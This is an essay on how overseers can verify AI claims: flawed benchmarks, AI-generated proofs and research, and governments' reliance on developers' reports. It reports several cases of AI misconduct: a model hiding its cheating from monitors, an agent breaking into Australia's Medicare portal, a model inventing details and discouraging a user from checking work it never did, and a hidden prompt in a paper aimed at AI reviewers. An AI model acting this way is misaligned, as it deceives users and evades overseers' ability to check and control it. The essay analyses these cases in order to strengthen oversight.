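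The difficulty is real, even though this can look like reasoning that no result could refute. Suppose monitoring finds 20 incidents one year and 5 the next. If it caught 80% of incidents in both years, the true number fell from 25 to about 6. But the counts would be the same if the true number stayed at 25 and the share caught fell from 80% to 20%.

Evidence about how the company trained the model could help tell them apart. OpenAI says it does not penalise a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before acting, because the model might learn to stop writing down incriminating thoughts. METR could read Sol's raw chain of thought, but it says testers would need deep access to a company's internal systems to check whether models are merely getting better at evading monitoring, and they don't normally get that access before a release. I also put less weight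 on the reassurance than METR does, because catching a model that hardly hides its cheating is weak evidence that the same monitoring would catch one that hides it well.

### Good answers marked wrong

As a model improves, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of its failures. Suppose the key is wrong for 5 of 100 questions. A model that answers half of the other 95 correctly misses about 48 of them, so the key causes roughly a tenth of its failures. If the model improves to 95% on those questions, it misses about 5, and the key causes about half of its failures.

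OpenAI noticed something like this with SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark explained the slow progress. The benchmark's 500 problems come from real bug reports in open-source projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and its solution counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests, which were often written for one particular fix. In 2024 three experts had reviewed each problem to remove unfair ones.

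OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an older model, o3, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that is not in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

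OpenAI chose problems that a model had trouble with, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole test. It represents about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. A model that solved all the problems except these would score about 84%, only slightly above the best score at the time.

Some models solved flawed problems, apparently because they had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about the problems. All three could reproduce parts of the official fixes or the exact wording of problem descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number.

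OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead. Within months it withdrew that advice.

### Incomplete answers marked right

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each of these by running its tests and examining failed attempts, and a researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks were broken, a figure between the two results. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the estimate leaves out any broken tasks the filter missed.

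With a score of 80.3%, the top model passed about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The engineers' higher count of broken tasks raises that minimum to 105. A model can pass a broken task by guessing what an over-strict test requires, by looking up the answer, or because the test is too lenient. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

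The engineers and the AI agents differed most over lenient tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers flagged them in 9.4% of all tasks, the agents in only 4.1%. The engineers were more critical in general and often gave a task several labels, so the gap doesn't prove that AI reviewers overlook faults that inflate AI models' scores, but it is still a reason not to leave such audits to AI reviewers. An audit that starts from a model's failures, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified did, is also unlikely to find wrong solutions that passed.

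OpenAI has an interest in how people rank its models, but these findings also embarrassed it, because one of its own models had remembered answers and its replacement test was broken.

### FrontierMath's corrections

When Epoch AI first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors, and it corrected mistakes as it found them. For example, its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that testing GPT-5.2 revealed faults in two problems that versions of the model should have received credit for solving.

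In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a systematic, AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. After a human review, Epoch released a new version on 12 June that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Some of these errors may have been too minor to count towards the early estimate, but the share of problems flagged for fatal errors was still more than four times that estimate.

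Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing agency's blog post, reports that all models' scores rose after the correction while their ranking stayed much the same. That is plausible, since an error in the answer key lowers the score of every model that solves the problem. As with the hamlet ratings in Vietnam, a measure can rank things roughly correctly and still get their levels wrong. The ranking is enough for a customer choosing between two models, but a company deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold needs to know its actual level of ability.

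OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has access to some problems that other companies can't see, which raised the worry that its models had an unfair advantage. But GPT-5.2 Pro solved 50% of the research-level problems held out from OpenAI and only 18% of the others, so Epoch saw no sign that access had inflated its score.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from almost a thousand contributors, on subjects from mathematics to classical ballet. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. They offered $500,000 in prizes and let anyone with an accepted question become a co-author of the paper. They accepted only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong.

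That rule was meant to select hard questions, but it also selected questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose that contributors write 1,000 questions, 40 of them with wrong keys, and that models correctly answer 85% of the other 960. The models fail 144 of the sound questions. They also "fail" practically all of the 40 faulty ones, because their answers don't match the key. The share of faulty questions therefore rises from 4% of those written to about 22% of those kept.

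The human reviewers who were supposed to catch such errors all had graduate degrees in their fields. But Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if this would take more than five minutes. The instructions estimated that a whole review would take three to five minutes. Most questions were at graduate level or above, so a reviewer often had time to judge whether an answer looked plausible, but not whether it was correct. These specialists had the same kind of information gap as Wen and colleagues' hurried raters.

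Another language model grades the exam by comparing each answer with the official one. It is instructed not to solve the problem or argue for any other answer, so it cannot correct a wrong key either. A model that gives the right answer to a question with a wrong key gets no credit.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, challenged the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse checked 321 questions with one of its agents and outside experts. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about half, while the rest depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives a similar figure.

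The exam's organisers then ran their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health. Several experts looked at each question, and its author could reply to objections. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with the official answer in about 18% of cases, or 25% if one dissenter was enough. They argue that one reviewer can easily miss a decades-old paper that settles the matter, and that some answers come from unpublished laboratory experience.

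The choice of method therefore seems to explain much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 30%. The organisers are right that a conflict with one published paper does not make an answer wrong, but an answer that outsiders cannot confirm from the literature is a poor basis for marking. The question writers also had a stake in the result, because they were defending their own questions. Across the whole exam, the organisers estimated disagreement at 15.4%, or about 385 questions. Even so, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors state in the *Nature* version of their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), that every question has a known solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

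The audits differ too much for their percentages to form a ranking of the tests:

| Test | Who found the errors | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, with six or more engineers per problem | 138 of 500 problems, chosen because a model struggled | 59.4% flawed |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI, with AI agents and five engineers per task | 286 of 731 tasks, chosen by a filter | 200 or 249 broken |
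| FrontierMath | Epoch, with AI help and then human review | The whole set | Errors in 42% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | FutureHouse, with an AI agent and outside experts | 321 questions | About 30% contradicted by research |
| Humanity's Last Exam, all subjects | The organisers, with experts and authors' replies | A sample of 300 | 15.4% disputed |

### Would an expert accept the work?

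Even sound tests may leave out much of what an expert cares about. In August 2025 METR reported on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use. It typically lacked documentation or adequate tests of its own, or was badly written.

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR asked project maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, to review AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers also reviewed human fixes that the projects had already adopted, without knowing which solutions came from an AI. They accepted only about two-thirds of the human fixes, and METR used that figure to adjust for their strictness and inconsistency. After the adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of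 the AI solutions that passed the tests.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI systems, which got only one attempt, while a human contributor can revise a rejected change and resubmit it. Maintainers also care about style and how easy the code will be to change in five years, which may not matter to someone who wants a script for one afternoon. Still, training a model to pass tests doesn't reward it for qualities the tests don't measure, as in Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model.

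Expert review can also confirm a score. Epoch asked the number theorist Ken Ono to look at GPT-5.2's solution to a problem he had written for FrontierMath. His review was generally favourable, though he had a reservation about the rigour of the written explanation, which the automatic scorer had not assessed.

### Better tests and their costs

OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new programming tests instead of adapting old bug reports that were never meant as tests. It also favours keeping tasks private and having trained reviewers grade each piece of work as a whole, as its GDPval test does for professional tasks. These changes would make it harder for models to memorise answers and would give credit for qualities that automatic tests miss. But they are expensive, and a convincing presentation can sway reviewers, as it did Wen and colleagues' raters.

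Secrecy makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. FutureHouse could challenge Humanity's Last Exam because the questions and answers were public. FrontierMath's problems were mostly private, so people outside Epoch had little chance of noticing that its estimate of 7% was much too low. A test's owner could let a few independent specialists inspect a private key under a confidentiality agreement, although each extra reader makes a leak more likely.

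The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam plan a version called HLE-Rolling, which they will update as people report errors and submit new questions. Regular updates would fix mistakes sooner and give models less time to learn the answers. They would also make it harder to compare a model tested in spring with one tested in autumn, unless someone reruns the older model.

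## AI-written mathematics and research: who can check it

Open research problems lack even the sometimes faulty answer keys that benchmarks have, so someone has to check the work itself. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Checking takes people much longer. The mathematician Álvaro Lozano-Robledo found even the roughly 40-page list of summaries overwhelming.

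OpenAI also supplied computer-checkable versions of the proofs for about 42% of the main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

### What a proof assistant checks

Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of argument with long computer calculations. After years of work, the referees could not certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer do it. The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* uses this story to explain proof assistants, programs in which mathematicians write a theorem and its proof in a formal language. OpenAI used one called Lean.

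A small core program in Lean checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof, however persuasive it sounds. Like the Soviet bomb test, the check gives a clear result to someone who could not have done the work. The person running Lean should also list the assumptions the proof relies on, because Lean lets users add assumptions without proving them.

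People still have to decide whether the formal statement says what the theorem claims. Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The twin prime conjecture holds that there are infinitely many such pairs, and generations of mathematicians have failed to prove it. Someone might write it for Lean like this:

for every N, there are two different primes p and q, both greater than N, with (p − q)² ≤ 4

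This works in ordinary arithmetic, because two numbers are at most 2 apart if the square of their difference is at most 4. But Lean's natural numbers do not include negative ones, so any subtraction that would go below zero gives 0. If p is 101 and q is 1009, then p − q is 0, which satisfies the condition. Any two large primes will do if the smaller one comes first. The statement therefore means only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved more than 2,000 years ago. Lean would rightly accept a proof of this statement, but that proof would not establish the twin prime conjecture.

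A number theorist who had never used Lean could easily approve that line, and a programmer who knew Lean's rule for subtraction might not notice that the rule makes the statement trivial. The checker needs to know both the mathematics and Lean, but only has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

### Problems in the formally checked results

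In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a $1 million prize, and published a 166-page paper with a Lean proof. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem probably holds, but the Lean check is no evidence that the paper's argument is correct.

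On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in particle physics, "exists", meaning roughly that it can be defined rigorously. OpenAI kept the 1,147-page written proof private while a committee of five physicists examined it. The committee later released the Lean code with an assessment. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University argues that the code proves only a weak kind of existence. OpenAI had described the result as part of another million-dollar prize problem, but under the official description of that problem, weak existence counts only if the solver also proves further properties.

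If Woit is right, the announcement may be misleading even if the proof is valid. He is a fierce critic of OpenAI, and according to a headline he quotes, the committee affirmed the result, but he and the committee may be judging different claims. A layperson who runs the code and sees no errors cannot tell from that whether it proves what OpenAI announced.

Lean also doesn't show whether an idea is new. OpenAI had published ten results in August, all with formal proofs, and said nobody had made progress on the main result for these problems in at least a decade. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. The specialists who read the text in detail noticed because they knew those papers.

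In a letter quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, twenty-five leading mathematicians object that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. One of them, James Maynard, told NPR that mathematicians believed the Navier–Stokes proof was correct, but that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). The proof may become easier to understand once someone rewrites it.

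### Manuscripts without a formal proof

Formal versions of proofs take time to produce. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), dates the written Yang–Mills proof to 9 September and the Lean version to 16 October. More than half of the main results in the October release had no Lean version when OpenAI published them.

A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that its checks before publication had missed. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

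Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The number of failures matters because even a low rate of convincing mistakes can produce many wrong proofs over thousands of attempts. Suppose the model correctly solves 350 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the other 3,650. Then 73 of its 423 apparent successes, about 17%, are wrong.

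Specialists also disagree about the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, in Chile, noticed that citations of other people's work were better in the papers he looked at. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

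Asking another AI system is quicker but may not establish whether a result is correct. The mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known claims, and its response described the result as a serious hallucination (Channel 24, 2026). That could be correct, or the weaker model could have failed to follow a correct proof.

### Experiments that ran but did not answer the question

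Empirical research has no equivalent of Lean. A computer can confirm that a program ran and produced the figures in a table, but not that the experiment was worth doing or supports the conclusion.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents could not look up the answers, and the researchers who wrote the papers could judge the results because they had spent months on the same questions. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors.

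The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But on a scale from 1 to 6, the original authors gave the two papers a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

The paper that scored 1 was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm for when changes in the data make the model less accurate. It tried several signals from inside the model, found they did not help, and concluded that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this reasoning "proof by example". A careful outsider could have made the same objection, but Nguyen also knew from his own work that those signals fail. He recognised the method the agent recommended instead as either a copy of one published method or part of another. An outsider would have seen a method that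 beat two established methods on synthetic data.

The other paper was about whether changing a model's weights, its internal numbers, could control its personality. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words. The reviewer, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, thought this measure might be circular. The agent also failed to make its models behave harmfully. Africa largely blamed the small, hand-made training sets, because he knew such behaviour is hard to produce even under good conditions. He found one by-product interesting, a model that took on a misaligned model's style but not its harmful behaviour, and he knew of no public paper reporting this.

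AI reviewers raised many of the same objections, including that the measure was circular, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, though an outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were bad, these results cannot show whether the stricter reviewer recognises good research or rejects everything.

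Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers, and Nguyen praised the candour of the paper he reviewed. A check for overselling might therefore have missed much of what was wrong.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose. The team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol, which showed many of the same faults. Reviewers who favour a rival approach might mark down a good paper, but the faults they listed were serious enough that bias is unlikely to explain both rejections.

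### Acceptance by peer reviewers

Some AI-written papers have passed blind peer review. Kirgis and colleagues recount that three manuscripts by a system called AI Scientist-v2 were submitted to a workshop at a 2025 conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The company Intology reported that a paper by its system Zochi was accepted to the main proceedings of another conference, though people had helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

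One in three is hardly an acceptance rate, and a single acceptance is weak evidence of quality. In 2014 and 2021 NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second time. If each committee accepts 24 papers in 100 and they agree on only 12 of those, both figures come out about right. Persistence therefore pays. A developer who submits 20 poor papers, each with a 10% chance, has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted:

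1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88

The journal Physics Letters B published an article based on an idea from GPT-5. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim looked at it and after a while realised it was nonsense, according to *Theoretical Physics Slop*.

Reviewers who hand the job to an AI system create another weakness. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a paper with a hidden instruction for AI reviewers to write "a balanced but ultimately good review". The instruction was in a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph.

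### Who found the enzyme system first?

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company hoped the system might lead to a gene-editing tool like CRISPR. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500, which the search narrowed to the 20 most compelling. An agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for one odd-looking enzyme.

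A biologist with the sequence can confirm that it contains the pattern, but finding out what the pattern does takes laboratory work. Outside scientists said the results did not yet demonstrate gene editing.

Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had found the associated RNA molecules more than a year earlier. The group had not published any of this. But he had used Claude throughout his research and uploaded drafts of his thesis and manuscripts, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on those drafts.

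Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists could not see those conversations (*Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The Irish Times, 2026). NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* adds that Anthropic had acknowledged earlier research on the enzyme itself and claimed only the pattern as new.

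Both accounts could be true. Even a perfect search of the literature would not have turned up Mestre's work, so a referee would have had to know what his group was doing to find it. Dated drafts could show that he was first, but not whether they had influenced Claude. Checking for influence would require Anthropic's training data and the exact prompts, which the company's report did not include. There is no established evidence that Claude used his work, and two groups can find the same pattern independently.

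A false claim of novelty is easier to expose when the earlier work has been published. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions that he had missed (The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

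### What the checker has to know

| Claim | What the checker needs |
|---|---|
| A Lean proof is valid | The ability to run Lean and inspect the proof's assumptions |
| It proves the theorem announced | Knowledge of Lean's conventions and the field's definitions |
| A proof in ordinary prose is correct | Enough expertise and time to follow every step |
| An experiment answers its question | Experience of what others have tried, including unpublished failures |
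| A discovery is new | Knowledge of the literature and of unpublished work elsewhere |

A competent programmer could do the first check, but perhaps only a few research groups in the world could do the last one. Those groups are often rivals. Mestre wanted credit for the enzyme system, and Nguyen and Africa had written their own papers on the questions they were grading. An overseer who needs specialists this close to the work may not find any who have no stake in the result.

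## Governments that depend on AI developers' own reports

A government that wants to know how a new AI model behaves usually has to ask the company that built it, and that company has a large stake in the answer. Here the overseer is a legislature, regulator or ministry, and the specialist is the developer.

An official can read three main kinds of document about a leading model, all written by its developer. A system card comes out with the model and describes its results on tests of ability and safety. A risk report sets out the company's argument that the danger from its models is low enough. An incident disclosure explains what happened when a model did something it should not have.

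Outsiders sometimes review these documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of the risk report that Anthropic issued in February, which concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. According to METR, the model was too capable for most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR judged the evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion, because its own tests and the model's public record since release supported it. An official who had only the original report would have reached the same conclusion on inadequate evidence, with little chance of noticing the missing answer.

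### Claude rates Claude's work

In September 2026 Anthropic published the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", a figure that no outsider could have produced. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Claude leads a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least collaborated, meaning that it did large parts under close direction.

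IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude rated the level of automation.

The line between collaborating and leading is a matter of judgement, and small mistakes there would change the result a good deal. Suppose Claude really leads a share t of the work and collaborates on the rest of the 90%, and that the rater mistakes one in ten collaborations for leading:

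t + 0.1 × (90 − t) = 26, so t ≈ 19

The true share would then be 19%, not 26%. The rise since February is harder to dismiss, provided the rater used the same standard for both months. Some of the records may also come from agents that tend to overstate how well their work went. It isn't clear whether Anthropic would prefer the figure to be too high or too low, since a high figure may impress investors but also supports its chief executive's call for slower development.

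### System cards and daily use

In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that he found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much more misaligned in use than their system cards had led him to expect. He attributes the difference partly to his own unusual way of working and partly to Anthropic relying too much on its own measurements and its staff's experience. He suspects that commercial pressure or some other bias may account for the rest.

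Claude models also did much of the testing for the Opus 4.6 system card. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, was alarmed that Anthropic, under time pressure, had used the model to debug the software used to evaluate it. He knew this because Anthropic had disclosed it, along with the risk that a misaligned model could influence its own tests.

An AI company employee commented under the Redwood Research essay that it had persuaded him current models were more misaligned than he had thought, although he believed Greenblatt's way of working brought out the misalignment more than most people's. But he argued that the models did not scheme against their training or pursue power, as many researchers had once feared models this capable might. This is a reasonable defence of calling the models "pretty aligned", but it does not help an official who has read a system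 card and wants to know how often the model will mislead its users about finished work.

The cards do contain embarrassing facts. Another commenter pointed to a case in the Opus 4.7 card where Anthropic's Mythos Preview had never started a subtask. When the user asked why the subtask was taking so long, the model invented technical details and discouraged him from checking.

### The Medicare portal

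On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending had failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then tried the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and messages, which the government released on 23 November, to reconstruct what happened next.

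The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the public page without a password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

| Stage, by Australian dates | Length |
|---|---|
| Breach on 19 June to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
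| Internal record to OpenAI's email of 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Email to the prime minister's office, told on 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 am to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, saw it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the fault on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The government's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until 19 September, after an adviser to the responsible minister asked whether anyone had told it.

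Services Australia had people who could test the server, so it lacked information more than expertise. Its own server logs were a source independent of OpenAI, but nobody seems to have noticed the intrusion in them until OpenAI's email arrived. Staff then searched the logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI admitted. While they were still searching, officials sent the minister a briefing that called the incident "low impact". The briefing's list of things for which there was no evidence closely followed the list in OpenAI's email.

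### The hearing of 6 October

A parliamentary committee questioned the company in Sydney. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said staff chose the inbox because they had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach technical people. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed the breach might never have come to light without the email.

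By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had obtained data from at least five federal and state websites, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI was reviewing tests going back to November 2025.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia. The committee could not check this. The number of transcripts matters less than the share of breaches the search would catch. If there had been two breaches, a search that catches 80% of breaches would miss both 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), while one that catches 30% would miss both 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). An outsider could estimate that share by planting known breaches among the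 transcripts and counting how many the company finds.

The companies at least answered questions. TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* reports that an Australian Senate committee had complained in 2024 of "disappointing avoidance" by large technology firms.

The government set up a task force and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. It has considered compulsory incident reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome. A deadline that runs from the company's discovery would have shortened the 29 days between discovery and reporting, but not the 54 days before discovery. OpenAI says it now monitors models in real time during tests, and that this let it report a later breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. A reporting law without a duty to monitor would favour companies that monitor less, since they would find fewer incidents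 to report.

How a law defines an incident also affects what developers must report. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already requires them to report "critical safety incidents", generally within 15 days of discovering them. These mostly involve death, injury or a risk of catastrophe, so a harmless look at Medicare's program files would probably not count.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

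The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new airliner before it carries passengers. The agency has too few engineers to examine every part, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to make checks on its behalf. Boeing selected and paid the employees who did this for the 737 MAX.

The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. According to an early safety analysis, it could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees, and The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that FAA engineers who had relied on the first figure did not know about the change. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had called the result catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that several of the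 authorised employees knew about this simulator result and had not told the FAA. The committee also obtained an internal survey from 2016 in which 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

Two of the aircraft crashed in less than five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, and killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that sets training requirements. (A jury acquitted one of them the next year.)

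The FAA had engineers who could have understood the change to MCAS, and it could have refused to approve the aircraft. Australia could not have blocked the release of OpenAI's model, and neither the United States nor the European Union requires companies to get government approval before releasing a model. The Medicare breach also went unnoticed for weeks, which could not happen with a plane crash. Congress responded to the crashes by giving the FAA a say in which employees Boeing authorises and by forbidding managers to interfere with those employees.

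### Who chooses the auditor

The European Commission has the strongest powers over AI developers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The maximum fine for a developer that refuses is 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission chooses the experts and they work for it, not the developer, but it still has to find people who know enough and have no ties to the companies. It may also have less power over a model like the one in the Medicare case, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

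Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An auditor with ordinary professional training could check whether a developer ran the tests it had promised, but would need the help of people who design such tests to judge whether they would catch a dangerous model. A register of AI auditors, as in California's approach, would make it easier to identify auditors and to complain about bad ones, but it would not show whether those listed are skilled.

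It also matters a great deal whether developers hire their own auditors, as companies do for their accounts. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment there with 473 factories. For about half of them, auditors were assigned at random and paid from a common fund, and other engineers repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the effect came from the choice of auditor. It also needed a good supply of people who could measure smoke, and far fewer people can audit a frontier model.

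The White House accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 is voluntary. President Trump encouraged the companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Each company can choose its auditor and decide what to show the auditor.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic compares these evaluators to the inspectors that regulators station in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank inspectors work for the regulator and do not need the bank's invitation.

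The agreements differ widely. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes Anthropic's terms, and Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms of OpenAI's agreement, signed on 16 November.

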